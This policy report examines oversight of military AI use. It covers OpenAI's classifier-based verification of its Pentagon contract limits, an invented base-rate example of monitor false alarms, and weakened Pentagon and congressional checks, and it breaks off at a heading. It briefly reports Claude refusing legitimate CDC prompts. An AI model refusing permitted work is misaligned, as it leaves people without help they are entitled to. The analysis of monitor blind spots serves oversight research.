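OpenAI presents its agreement as an answer to this problem. It criticises other AI companies for relying mainly on usage policies in national security work, and says its own design "will enable us to independently verify that these red lines are not crossed". The company will run its own classifiers and provide security-cleared engineers to help the government use the system. Cleared safety and alignment researchers will also be "in the loop".

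OpenAI can verify anything this way only if its classifiers cover all the traffic, including the most secret programmes, and an OpenAI employee, not just a Pentagon administrator, receives the results. That employee also needs clearance for the programme and enough background to understand what a request was for. OpenAI has not said how many people do this work, who stores the logs, or whether its staff can open a flagged prompt. "In the loop" could mean either that researchers read flagged requests every morning or that they take a call when the software goes wrong.

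The claim is also a forecast, since OpenAI published it on 28 February, the day after reaching the agreement, and wrote about verification in the future tense. It is good evidence of what the company meant to build, but not of whether the classifiers later ran as planned or whether anyone acted on what they flagged. The best-known criticism is no more informative. In an internal memo reported by the news site The Information, Amodei called the safety layer in OpenAI's deal "safety theater". He was writing as a rival, hours after the Pentagon had said it would cut ties with his company, and the court's summary of the memo gives no technical reason for his view.

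The basic design is plausible. The risk scores on Claude Gov show that a monitor can run beside a model in a classified setting, so the new part of OpenAI's claim is that it controls the monitor. The weak point is that OpenAI's staff depend on the Pentagon. The Defense Department's security agency vetted Anthropic for 18 months before clearing the company for top secret work, and the government can withdraw a clearance. OpenAI's researchers would therefore need the continuing permission of the body they were checking. Even if the arrangement works as described, it falls short of an external check unless the researchers are also free to report what they find.

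### What a classifier can and cannot detect

A classifier is a program, often a small AI model, that scores how closely a piece of text resembles examples of a forbidden use. When the score passes a threshold chosen by the operator, the system may block the request, alert a reviewer or only log it. Classifiers work best when the wording reveals the forbidden purpose, as when a user asks for a file on the private life of a named American journalist.

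Many limits on military AI depend on facts that may not appear in the model's prompts or answers. OpenAI's surveillance clause covers intentional surveillance of US persons, but a phone number does not show its owner's nationality or why an analyst is interested in it. The clause on autonomous weapons depends on human control, which may come only after the model has answered. A request to rank 12 vehicles by threat can read the same whether it comes from a training exercise, a strike that an officer will review, or a strike that nobody will review.

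Surveillance is particularly hard to recognise because harmless-looking steps can add up to it. Translating messages, matching names across two lists and putting events in date order are ordinary office tasks. Together they produce the start of a profile of one person, and repeating them for a million people amounts to mass surveillance. This can happen without anyone trying to fool the classifier, since intelligence offices routinely divide their work into steps. Software that looked for patterns over weeks of activity would probably do better than software that scores one request at a time, but it would need a long record of who had asked what, which a military would hesitate to let a company hold.

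Detection is also difficult when forbidden requests are rare, because most of the requests flagged may be permitted ones. Suppose, as an invented example, that military users send a model 1,000,000 requests a day and 10 of them are forbidden. If the classifier catches 90 percent of forbidden requests and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of permitted ones, it will flag about 9 forbidden requests a day and about 1,000 permitted ones.

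| Invented example, one day | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden requests | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Permitted requests | about 1,000 | about 998,990 | 999,990 |
| All requests | about 1,009 | about 998,991 | 1,000,000 |

Only 9 of the 1,009 flags, or about 0.9 percent, are correct. The classifier wrongly flags just one in a thousand permitted requests, but there are almost a million such requests, so it produces about 1,000 false flags.

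Somebody with a clearance then has to find those nine forbidden requests among the 1,009 flags. At five minutes per flag, this takes 84 hours, or a full day's work for about 11 people. If each flag takes half an hour, because the reviewer has to find out what operation the request belonged to, it takes about 63 people. They would also need access to many separate programmes, although secrecy rules exist partly to stop one person from seeing so many. Each reviewer would dismiss about 111 innocent requests for every forbidden one, and could easily get into the habit of dismissing them.

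The operator could raise the threshold to reduce false alarms, but would then usually miss more forbidden requests. A second check on the flagged requests helps more. If it kept eight of the nine correctly flagged requests and only 1 percent of the false alarms, reviewers would have about 18 requests a day to examine, almost half of them forbidden. To perform that well, the second check would need information that the first lacked, such as the user's assignment or the source of the data, because two classifiers that use the same text tend to make the same mistakes.

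A forbidden use is also more likely to be detected if it continues. At the same catch rate, a programme that made 10 forbidden requests a day for a month would produce about 270 correct flags, and a reviewer who recognised just one could start asking questions. This assumes that the classifier's misses are random. If it consistently fails to flag the kind of request the programme makes, it may miss the whole programme.

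### Whom could a supplier tell?

If a cleared engineer at a supplier finds a request that appears to break the contract, the engineer's manager and chief executive may not have clearance for the programme. The Pentagon office that runs the contract can hear the complaint, but it is part of the organisation under suspicion. An inspector general or a congressional committee can receive classified complaints through the proper channels, but they might decide that a lawful use that broke only the contract was a commercial matter.

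The engineer cannot give the press the details, because disclosing classified information without authority can be a crime. The company, in much the same position, could announce that it was ending a contract but might be unable to say why. OpenAI also expects to join a Pentagon working group with other AI companies, cloud providers and military officials. Such a group can discuss a general weakness in safeguards, but a supplier could hardly use it to raise suspicions about a secret operation in front of its competitors.

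Even asking how a model is used can be risky for its supplier. During an active military operation, an Anthropic executive made a comment about Claude's use to a company that supplies the Pentagon with operational software. Michael's memorandum of 2 March treated this as Anthropic's leadership questioning a permitted use, and gave it as one reason for calling the company a supply-chain risk. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the record does not show whether the comment was about law, morality or Claude's ability to do the job. Anthropic did not try to stop the use, and Amodei told the Pentagon that the company did not object to it.

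The California judge wrote that a supplier does not become a potential adversary by asking probing questions. At the Washington hearing, Judge Henderson said she did not see "any evidence of maliciousness", as Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports. But she was outvoted, and the designation that followed the question still stands, which may make other suppliers wary of asking similar questions.

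Limited visibility may suit the company as well as the customer, because a supplier that cannot see the prompts never has to choose between acting on a breach and ignoring it. A lot of money is at stake. The Pentagon cancelled an agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million, and the company gave the appeals court evidence of possible cancellations worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. Employees push in the other direction, and some at OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic in a personal capacity, but employees can object only to what they know about.

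### Remedies short of leaving, and the limits of leaving

The effect of ending a contract also depends on where the model runs. A supplier can cut off access within minutes if the model runs in its own cloud, but a copy on a government-controlled network can keep working after the contract ends. Hegseth ordered Anthropic to keep providing service during the six-month phase-out, so the military could go on using Claude after rejecting Anthropic's terms. The June presidential memorandum's bar on disabling military systems without approval applies even when a company has safety concerns about how the military is using its model, as The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting ‘most advanced AI’ into military hands* points out.

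A supplier could instead withhold the next version. Ramasamy explained that Anthropic cannot patch a deployed Claude model like ordinary software, and has to train a new model to replace it completely. Each replacement gives the company another chance to refuse, or to train the model differently, although the Pentagon and its contractors test every version before using it. But the old model keeps running in the meantime, and a breach may be over long before the new one is ready.

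A supplier could in principle sue for breach of contract, but it would need evidence from a network it may be unable to enter, and it would struggle to quantify its own loss. The people with the most to lose from illegal surveillance or a badly supervised strike are not parties to the contract. A supplier would do better to negotiate remedies before signing, such as the right to refer a suspected breach to a named examiner who already holds the necessary clearances.

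### The government's reply: no veto for suppliers

The administration argues that a company should not police military operations at all. When Hegseth announced Anthropic's designation on 27 February, he accused the company of trying "to seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". He added that the president and the American people, not "unelected tech executives", should decide the fate of the armed forces. Stanciuc reports that the appeals court majority similarly left the balancing of risks to the president and the defense secretary.

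This view has considerable merit, because a supplier sees a small part of an operation at best, and a refusal at the wrong moment could lead to deaths. If the invented classifier blocked requests instead of flagging them, it would stop nine forbidden requests a day and refuse about 1,000 permitted ones. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some legitimate prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, and Anthropic had to work with the government and its partners to fix the problem. A pilot under fire could not wait for a fix, though a health agency usually can.

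To check whether a limit was kept, a company needs only to see the records afterwards, not a veto that lets it stop operations. Anthropic offered the Pentagon contract language disclaiming any operational veto. The monitor on Claude Gov could not have served as a veto, because it could score prompts but not block them.

The Pentagon's better argument against letting suppliers read the records is that prompts can reveal targets, informants and plans, and each company that holds them gives foreign spies another place to look. Michael also raised Anthropic's employment of foreign nationals, and Anthropic replied that other leading AI companies employ them too. The risk of spying is a sound reason to keep the prompts from a commercial supplier, especially one with a financial interest in staying quiet. It is a much weaker reason to keep them from a security-cleared examiner who works for neither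 the supplier nor the Pentagon, and who could start with the prompts that received the highest risk scores.

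## How well do the military's own checks work?

The Pentagon's own lawyers, testers and investigators can read what its users ask of a model. They already hold the clearances that a supplier's engineers have to ask for, and some of them can stop a weapon before it reaches a unit. A new system goes through their checks in roughly the order shown here.

| Check | What it examines | Whom it reports to |
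|---|---|---|
| Legal review | Whether the law of war forbids the weapon itself | The military service that wants the weapon |
| Senior review under Directive 3000.09 | Whether an autonomous weapon's design, tests and safeguards are good enough | The deputy defense secretary, who can waive it |
| Operational testing | Whether the weapon works in realistic conditions | The defense secretary and Congress |
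| Responsible AI staff | Whether AI projects follow the department's ethical principles | The under secretary for research and engineering |
| Inspector general | Waste, abuse and rule-breaking anywhere in the department | The defense secretary and Congress |
| Civilian-harm offices | How operations hurt civilians, and how to prevent it | Commanders and the Pentagon's policy office |

### Legal review covers the weapon and little of its use

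Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires a state to determine whether a new "weapon, means or method of warfare" would break international law in some or all circumstances. More than 170 states have joined the protocol. The United States has not, but the Pentagon has required legal reviews of its weapons since 1974.

In the United States, a lawyer from the service that wants the weapon usually reviews it. The lawyer asks whether the weapon is of a kind that causes needless suffering, whether its users can direct it at a military target, and whether a treaty bans it. These questions concern the weapon in its intended use. A drone that reliably tells tanks from buses on a test range would probably pass, and other lawyers would then advise commanders on particular strikes.

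The legal review of new weapons is poorly suited to AI. A targeting model, unlike a rifle, can change with each update after its review, so someone has to decide which updates need a new one. A language model that ranks targets for an officer may never be reviewed. It could count as a "means or method of warfare" under Article 36, but American policy is written for weapons and weapon systems. Governments do not have to publish their reviews, and outsiders usually cannot find out whether one took place.

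The reviewers' careers also depend on the leadership whose weapons they examine. In February 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth moved to replace the top uniformed lawyers of the Army, Navy and Air Force, saying he did not want them to be roadblocks to the president's orders. Nobody has shown that a weapons review came out differently as a result, but the reviews are rarely public.

### Directive 3000.09 and the missing update

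Ashton Carter, then deputy defense secretary, issued Directive 3000.09 in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). The directive's testing rules apply even to weapons exempt from senior review. In a letter to Hegseth on 12 June, Arizona senator Gallego (2026) wrote that the procedures are meant to ensure that weapons work as intended, stay within a defined area, allow someone to stop them and resist enemy manipulation.

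Three senior officials must also approve the weapon before formal development begins: the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman review it again before fielding, with the under secretary for acquisition in place of the one for research and engineering.

Many existing weapons are exempt from senior review. A ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles under an operator's supervision is exempt because it defends a crewed vessel and targets objects rather than people. A missile that homes in on a target a person has selected is also exempt. These exemptions probably help explain why no weapon had yet had to undergo senior review when the Pentagon disclosed this in 2019. The deputy secretary can also waive senior review, but not the legal review, in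 cases of urgent military need. Congress now requires reports on these waivers.

The last revision, in January 2023, lengthened the directive from 15 pages to 24. It added a flowchart of go/no-go decisions and a working group to help officials through them. Advocates and experts told Breaking Defense that the revision clarified the old policy without imposing any major new limits on development.

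The update that Trump ordered in June was due by 3 September. By early December the Pentagon had apparently not released a new version. It may have missed the deadline, or finished the text and kept it internal. Either way, the 2023 text is the latest that outsiders can read, so they cannot tell what has changed.

The instruction to update the directive contains few details about the new text. According to the White House, it should ensure "the deliberate adoption of AI systems that respect the chain of command". That sentence doesn't mention human judgment over the use of force, the central standard in the 2023 version, but it doesn't order the standard's removal either. Gallego asked how the new directive would prevent friendly fire, including from targets recommended by decision-support systems, and requested answers by 26 June. According to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s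 plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026), the Pentagon has disclosed little about how it applies the directive to particular weapons.

An update could also widen the directive. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the whole kill chain, the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it, should itself count as a weapon system. Under that definition, software like Maven might need testing and approval that the directive does not now require for it. CSIS also notes that the June memorandum puts the directive on a fixed revision cycle for the first time. Annual reviews make sense because the current text predates the military's use of Claude. But if the Pentagon does not publish the results, outsiders will have to check its weapons against a rule that may have changed without their knowledge.

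Hegseth has meanwhile pressed ahead with the forces that would use such weapons. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that a 30 November memo sets a timetable for a new four-star headquarters for drones and other uncrewed systems. The Pentagon is to send Trump its choice of commander by 7 January, and the command should begin operating by 1 October 2027. The milestones Vincent lists do not include the revised directive.

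### The test office after the cuts

Of all the checks that apply before a weapon is used, the office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation is the closest to an external one. Congress created it in 1983. The military services run most tests of their own weapons, usually after spending years arguing for the money to buy them. The office approves the plans for the most important tests, judges the results and reports to Congress every year. A major weapon normally cannot go into full production until the office has given its assessment.

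On 27 May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office to eliminate duplicate work and any functions not required by statute. Its civilian workforce shrank from 126 posts, 106 of them filled, to 30, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns*. The office oversaw 173 weapons programmes in 2025 and removed 90 of them from its oversight list after the order. Some had been cancelled or merged with other programmes, and officials decided that others no longer needed oversight.

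The workload per person still went up. Before the order, there were about 1.6 programmes for each filled civilian post. If no new programmes were added to the list, the remaining 83 come to about 2.8 for each of the 30 posts, an increase of roughly 70 percent. This is a rough measure, because the staff figures include administrators and leave out military personnel.

GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing*, published on 30 June 2026, describes the effects. Action officers, who assess individual programmes, told GAO they had received more programmes, programmes in unfamiliar fields, or both. A stoppage on a support contract disrupted their access to test data for about two months, and losing secure workspace made it harder to oversee tests involving classified information. They also feared that the services might use the "middle tier" of acquisition, a fast route for buying weapons, to avoid some tests.

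GAO acknowledges that the reorganisation streamlined some processes, but it concludes that the cuts limit the depth and breadth of oversight. The action officers went further and warned that weapons could reach troops with undocumented shortcomings. They have an interest in a larger office, and their warning concerns a risk, not a weapon that has already failed. Even so, the warning will be hard to disprove, because the office responsible for finding such faults has lost most of its civilian staff.

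AI adds to the work of testing because each result covers one version of a model under one set of conditions, and the next version may behave differently. An office with 30 civilian posts will have to choose which updates to test.

### What ten components told GAO about Responsible AI

The Pentagon uses the term "Responsible AI" for its effort to make AI systems safe and trustworthy. The department adopted ethical principles in 2020, turned them into six tenets in a 2021 memo, and in 2022 listed 64 lines of effort for putting them into practice. The tenets, which cover matters such as governance, testing and monitoring, carry less force than Directive 3000.09. "It's a memo, right, at the end of the day," said Alissa Czyz, who directed GAO's review, in NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026).

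The staff who promote the tenets also have an awkward job. Officials told GAO that the Responsible AI Division's task was to speed up adoption by building trust through assessment and monitoring, and also to streamline regulatory barriers. According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 14 October, the division is part of the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which gives guidance that each part of the military carries out.

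GAO surveyed ten Pentagon components between 12 June and 14 August 2025 and asked each about one AI project. The components were the Army, Navy, Air Force, Space Force, Marine Corps, Special Operations Command, Cyber Command and three defence agencies. The projects ranged from automatic target recognition to agentic AI, which can carry out tasks with little supervision. The Pentagon counted 378 uses of AI in February 2026 and thought the true number was probably higher. GAO warned that ten projects cannot represent all of these. NPR and EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) reported that the answers were mixed.

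| What the component reported about its project | Components out of 10 |
|---|---|
| At least one step towards applying the governance tenet | 10 |
| An oversight body set up, or begun, in guidance | 9 |
| Steps towards regular oversight activities in guidance | 7 |
| Continuous monitoring of outputs after deployment | 7 (the other 3 did not know) |
| Risks identified for use in operations | 6 |
| No requirements that matched the Responsible AI tenets | 4 |

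The survey relies partly on officials' answers about their own projects. Their admissions are more convincing than their reassurances, because an official gains little by telling an auditor that a project has no matching requirements. Some of the projects were at an early stage, however, and may have acquired requirements later. The six teams that identified risks may have looked harder than the four that did not, and their systems were not necessarily worse.

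Other answers bear more directly on classified work, which is done on networks that outsiders cannot reach. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) highlights a Marine Corps response that the department's Responsible AI tools, which are used to check AI, were not available in the classified environment. An Air Force response was a complaint that suppliers' proprietary models revealed too little about their data and algorithms.

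The central division had also filled only three of its 10 posts, and officials doubted they would fill the rest during a restructuring. In April, 29 of the 64 lines of effort were unfinished. The Responsible AI Working Council, where the components are supposed to share problems, did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials blamed other priorities, including a toolkit for generative AI. Four components told GAO that they had problems during that time that the council might have helped with. The council still has no charter setting out its duties or how often it should meet.

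The Pentagon agreed by email to GAO's recommendations that it write the charter and deal with the staffing problem. It had done neither by 22 October, but that was only eight days after publication, so the delay proves little. The Pentagon's response to an earlier GAO review is better evidence. That review recommended a timetable for defining the department's AI workforce. The Pentagon partially agreed and sent a plan in August 2024, but by September 2025 it had given GAO no further information.

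### After the damage: the inspector general and the civilian-harm offices

The Department of Defense Office of Inspector General (DoD OIG) can open an inquiry without permission from the unit it is investigating, and it can demand records. It also tracks what happens to its recommendations. After evaluating how the Pentagon's AI office governs and buys AI, DoD OIG made two recommendations. It marked one as closed, which it does only after verifying that the work is done, and the other as resolved, which means that managers have agreed to act or proposed a remedy. Many announcements about military AI don't distinguish between planned and verified work.

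The inspector general's independence is limited in the areas where AI records are most likely to be. By law, the defense secretary can stop an inquiry that needs access to sensitive operational plans or intelligence, if national security requires it. The inspector general must then inform Congress within 30 days, but this notice does not give anyone access to the records.

A president can also fire an inspector general. In January 2025 Trump dismissed Robert Storch, the Pentagon's inspector general, and more than a dozen inspectors general at other agencies. A federal judge later found that the dismissals broke the law on notifying Congress, but did not reinstate anyone. The Pentagon office has nevertheless continued to publish critical findings, including one about the head of its own department, which few internal watchdogs could do. In December 2025 it found that Hegseth had breached department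 policy by sending details of a planned strike in Yemen from a personal phone over the messaging app Signal.

The civilian-harm offices are younger and weaker. In December 2023, the Pentagon issued a department-wide policy on preventing and responding to civilian harm (Myers, 2023, *Pentagon revamps how it prevents, handles collateral damage in strikes*). Specialists help commanders understand who lives and works near a target, and they assess reports of casualties afterwards. The Pentagon set up a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence to train these specialists and collect lessons from past strikes.

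In March 2025 several news organisations reported that the Pentagon planned to close the centre and the policy office for civilian harm. Congress had written the centre into statute, so the Pentagon could not lawfully abolish it without Congress, but such a statute does not guarantee many staff. In June 2026 Gallego asked Hegseth what civilian-harm capacity covered autonomous weapons and decision-support systems. He also asked whether the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which develops autonomous weapons, had any dedicated civilian-harm staff.

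The Minab strike shows why the answer matters, because it is these specialists' job to notice when a building on an old military map has become a school.

### One superior for the user and the checker

Insiders can act sooner than outsiders and use information that outsiders can't see. A tester can watch a weapon fail on a range before it has hurt anyone, while courts and reporters usually get involved after the harm is done. A military lawyer who knows the aircraft, the munition and the rules of engagement can give an opinion in the minutes before a target moves. Central Command's preliminary assessment of the Minab strike drew on files that no outsider has seen, and it reached a conclusion that embarrassed the command.

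The weakness is that nearly all these people work for the same secretary as the units they check. Hegseth does not need to overrule a tester's finding if he can remove the tester with a one-page memo. Even a leader acting in good faith will tend to cut the people who ask for more time if he believes that slowness is the main danger.

Emil Michael's position shows how closely the roles can overlap. As under secretary for research and engineering, he led the talks in which the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic drop its limits. Under the 2023 directive, whoever holds that post is also one of the three officials who must approve an autonomous weapon before development. The AI office, including its Responsible AI staff, has reported to him since August 2025, having previously reported to the deputy secretary. A member of that staff with doubts about a supplier's model would now raise them with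 the organisation that negotiated the contract.

Legal status seems to have made some difference. The test office and the inspector general both exist by statute, and both still produce unwelcome information, though the test office produces less of it. The Responsible AI council was based on a memo, and it stopped meeting without anyone having to announce its end. But a statute may not protect much, since the test office kept its legal duties and still lost most of its civilian posts.

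### The Pentagon's case for speed

Hegseth argues that the old process was itself a danger. In a speech at SpaceX in January, he called "staffing and committee cycles measured in months and years" unacceptable and said that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment". He wrote that redundant and non-essential functions in the test office were hindering the rapid deployment of the best systems, and estimated that the changes would save $300 million a year. A spokesperson for the Pentagon's counter-drone task force made the same case in October, saying the task force would not accept "a slow-moving bureaucracy" when the threat moves fast (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*).

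Troops under attack from cheap drones are in danger every day that a working defence waits to be tested. In Ukraine, both sides have changed their drones' software and radio links within weeks to get past the other's jamming, and a review designed for a fighter jet is too slow to keep up with those changes.

Some of the checks the Pentagon has let shrink may not have been causing the delay. Senior review under Directive 3000.09 had not delayed any weapon by 2019, because none had gone through it. The prospect of review may have discouraged some designers from proposing weapons that would need it, but the 2023 flowchart and working group were meant to deal with that. The Responsible AI council also could not have slowed many projects during the months when it did not meet.

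The complaint is stronger against operational testing, which does take time, but having fewer testers does not shorten a test. A programme that officials dropped from the oversight list because they no longer saw a need for oversight may well reach troops sooner, but only because the test office does not spend time checking it.

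## What can Congress, its auditors and the courts see?

Members of Congress, GAO auditors and federal judges do not work for the defense secretary, and the law allows all of them to handle classified information. A target file or a query log can therefore reach someone outside the Pentagon without becoming public. Whether that happens depends on who knows to ask for it and how hard the executive branch resists.

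### What a committee can demand

The armed services and appropriations committees of the House and Senate, which the law calls the congressional defense committees, oversee weapons and military operations. Each house also has an intelligence committee that oversees the spy agencies and their surveillance. A model that searches intercepted messages for a suspect and then helps rank that person as a target falls under both kinds of committee, but each might see only part of the process.

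Members of Congress may see secrets because voters elected them, but their aides need clearances, and the executive branch can restrict its most sensitive briefings to a handful of people. In 2003 the White House told Senator Jay Rockefeller, the senior Democrat on the Senate intelligence committee, about a secret surveillance programme. He wrote to Vice President Dick Cheney that he was neither a technician nor a lawyer and could not evaluate the programme without consulting his staff. A senator briefed in a closed room on how a targeting model works could have the same problem.

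A committee can also subpoena documents and witnesses. If an official refuses, the House or Senate can vote to hold the official in contempt, but a federal prosecutor, who works for the same administration, decides whether to bring charges. Congress can sue instead, but that is slow. A House committee subpoenaed Don McGahn, a former White House counsel, in April 2019 but did not question him until June 2021.

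Control of money tends to work faster. The defense authorisation act for fiscal 2026 withheld a quarter of the travel budget of Hegseth's office until the Pentagon gave the armed services committees unedited video of its strikes on alleged drug boats. The Senate committee's bill for fiscal 2027 uses the same method. In Bill Sponsor's text of *Senate Bill 4784* (2026), one section limits the Air Force secretary's travel money until a briefing on a laboratory project, and two others limit travel money for the under secretary for research and engineering, Emil Michael. A committee could likewise withhold travel money until the Pentagon hands over the Maven logs from the first week of the Iran campaign.

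Members have less freedom to tell the public what they learn. The Constitution protects them from prosecution for what they say in Congress. Senator Mike Gravel relied on this in 1971 when he read parts of the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, into a subcommittee's record. But each house can punish its members, and a member who reveals secrets may lose a committee seat and all future briefings. The Senate intelligence committee can vote to publish classified information, but if the president objects, the full Senate decides.

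The Pentagon also tries to control who talks to Congress. In October 2025, Hegseth and his deputy told staff to clear their contacts with lawmakers through a central office. *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) describes a year of public disagreements between the Pentagon and Congress.

The majority party holds most of these powers, because its chairs schedule hearings, issue subpoenas and draft the defence bill. Gallego and Warren were in the minority when they wrote their letters about military AI, so the Pentagon had no legal duty to answer them. Democrats won both houses in November, and their chairs will take over these powers in January 2027.

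### What the Pentagon must report

Regular reports have an advantage over subpoenas because they arrive even if nobody in Congress suspects a problem. The main reporting duties on autonomous weapons come from the annual defence authorisation acts.

| Act and section | What the Pentagon must report | To whom | Is it public? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2024, section 251 | Changes to Directive 3000.09, within 30 days | Defence committees | No duty to publish |
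| Fiscal 2025, section 1066 | Lethal autonomous weapons approved, given a waiver, under review or refused | Defence committees | The report must be unclassified, but it can have a classified annex |
| Fiscal 2026, section 1061 | Waivers of Directive 3000.09 | Defence committees | No duty to publish |

The 2025 duty is the most useful of the three. DefenseScoop (2024) reported that the Pentagon must give the dates of approvals and waivers, and that the duty ends on 31 December 2029. A complete list would show whether the Pentagon now uses senior review, which no weapon had gone through by 2019. But an empty list would not show why it was empty, because weapons that officials consider exempt never appear on it.

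For each waiver, the 2026 act requires a description of the weapon, the reason for the waiver and its expected duration, according to AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions*. A committee can use these details to follow up, for example by asking a year later whether a six-month waiver has ended.

Section 1533 of the 2026 act concerns the assessment and oversight of AI models. LawAI, a legal research institute, counts it among the act's most important AI provisions. Section 1535 creates a steering committee to write policy for systems "more advanced than any existing advanced artificial intelligence systems" (bill text quoted in DefenseScoop, 2025). The committee must report to Congress by 31 January 2027.

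None of these duties requires the Pentagon to tell Congress how often an officer rejected a target that software had proposed, or whether an analyst used a language model to search Americans' data. The reports cover how the Pentagon approves weapons and writes policy, and they mostly leave out decision-support systems.

### When AI drafts the report

Pentagon officials now use AI to write some of the reports that Congress relies on. In *The Pentagon claims a 1,775% boost in AI use is paying off* (Rogelberg, 2026), Michael describes an annual report that would take staff 200 hours. He says he loads "all the papers" into the software and gets a draft in five hours. Jacob Glassman, a deputy assistant secretary, said that a short-staffed team had used GenAI.mil for a report to Congress and called the result its best in five years.

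According to the GAO, the number of reports that Congress requires from the Pentagon rose from 500 in 2000 to about 1,400 in 2020. Committee staff cannot read all of them closely, and late reports are of little use.

Still, a report is good evidence only if somebody found the facts and can answer for them. Staff had probably spent some of the 195 hours saved on formatting, and Congress loses nothing if a machine does that. But they may have spent some calling a unit whose figures did not match its headquarters'. A model that drafts from existing papers cannot find a waiver that nobody filed, and it may add a claim that the papers do not support. It also writes smoothly about matters on which the papers contain little information, so an aide reading the report has fewer clues about what to question.

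Glassman's praise does not settle the question, because he did not name the report and the team that produced it also judged it. A committee could protect itself with little effort by requiring each office to list the documents it gave the model and to name the person who checked each figure, who could then testify about it.

### The fiscal 2027 bill

The Senate Armed Services Committee approved its FY2027 defense authorization bill by 18 votes to 9 on 10 June 2026 and reported it to the Senate on 15 June as S. 4784. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026), the full committee and six of its seven subcommittees worked in closed session. The public could therefore read the bill's rules on military AI but not follow the committee's debate over them.

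Section 1647 would write much of Directive 3000.09 into law, so the Pentagon could no longer change those parts by itself. It would also extend the rules to AI that helps validate a target or decide whether to engage it, which is the kind of work Maven does. But the section exempts "autonomous or semi-autonomous systems that are not weapon systems", and a Pentagon lawyer could argue that Maven is one of them.

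The section's stated policy is to "maximize uses of autonomy and artificial intelligence capabilities to the extent practicable" while providing "appropriate human oversight". The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the section largely follows a bill by the Democratic senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed, and that the committee's Republican majority accepted it into the draft. Coons and Reed had asked for "continuous and rigorous human oversight" in the U.S. Senate's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (2026). An examiner could test whether oversight was continuous by looking for gaps in a log, but would find it much harder to test whether oversight was "appropriate".

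The bill tries to define "appropriate levels of human judgment", a phrase the directive leaves undefined. It bases the levels on risk. For weapons, Level 1 covers those that pose little or no risk to human life if they fail, and Level 2 covers those that pose moderate to high risk. The definition does not state how much a person must do at either level. Level 2 brings the full set of testing requirements, but the test office that would oversee them faces a proposed budget cut of two-thirds.

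Three uses of AI would become illegal unless another statute allows them. The first ban covers "the decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon", and its wording is fairly clear. Another covers lethal force by an autonomous weapon "without incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment", so its scope depends on the definition just described.

Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) says the surveillance ban covers using the technology to monitor, track, profile or target people in the United States. It would protect anyone "reasonably believed to be in the United States", including the foreign student in Ohio whom OpenAI's contract probably leaves out, and it applies wherever the data came from. But it exempts "activities conducted in accordance with applicable provisions of law", so it forbids little that is not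 already illegal.

The ban's scope is also unclear. A later subsection applies section 1647's requirements only to lethal autonomous weapons and AI used in lethal targeting, which would exclude a language model that summarises Americans' messages for an intelligence analyst. The senators may have meant the ban to be exempt from this restriction, since it forbids the secretary to use any "artificial intelligence capability" in these ways, but a court would have to decide.

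Other provisions would improve the evidence that an external check needs. Covered systems would have to keep "records of target selection data, decision logic, and human operator actions" so that someone could review a strike afterwards, although this duty would apply only "to the maximum extent practicable". The Pentagon would also run a repository of incidents, including cases in which software chose a target against the commander's intent, even if nobody fired. Operators could report concerns without fear of reprisal.

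But the evidence might not reach Congress. The bill requires an annual report to the defence committees until 2037 "on the administration of this section", without specifying its contents or whether it must be unclassified. The Pentagon could comply by sending a page on its working groups. Another section calls for detailed figures on GenAI.mil, including the average length of users' prompts and how often they return within 30 days. Congress would learn from them how much Pentagon staff use the platform, but very little about whether they keep within its limits.

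The bill would also change who reviews a weapon. Section 1647 would give the task to the under secretary for research and engineering, or someone else the defense secretary picks, in consultation with the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs. The under secretary for policy would no longer take part. But approvals would expire after three years, and weapons exempt under the old process would need a review.

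The House passed its own bill, H.R. 8800, on 22 July by 216 votes to 212, according to LegiScan's *US HB8800* (2026). MeriTalk reports that the bill would create a department-wide programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities, from development to operation. The programme would be broader than the Senate's repository, which covers weapons and targeting. A subcommittee draft from the House Armed Services Committee also had sections on deploying new AI models rapidly and updating the policy on autonomous systems.

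House members Don Beyer, Tom Barrett and Sara Jacobs introduced a separate bill with a stricter rule on 17 July, Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026) reports. For five years, commanders would have to verify AI-generated targets with a non-AI source. This would be easier to check than "appropriate" judgment, because the file on each target would show whether there was a second source.

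In July, a Senate vote to begin debating its bill failed 50–46. On 8 December the leaders of the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a negotiated text based on both bills. The House published a version the same day, but the two still differed, according to Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026). The House text, the House Rules Committee's *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), includes a section on the test office's deputy directors and the availability of its annual reports. This report quotes Section 1647 as the Senate committee worded it in June. The section was not law on 8 December, and the negotiators could change or drop any of it.

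### How far the GAO's access goes

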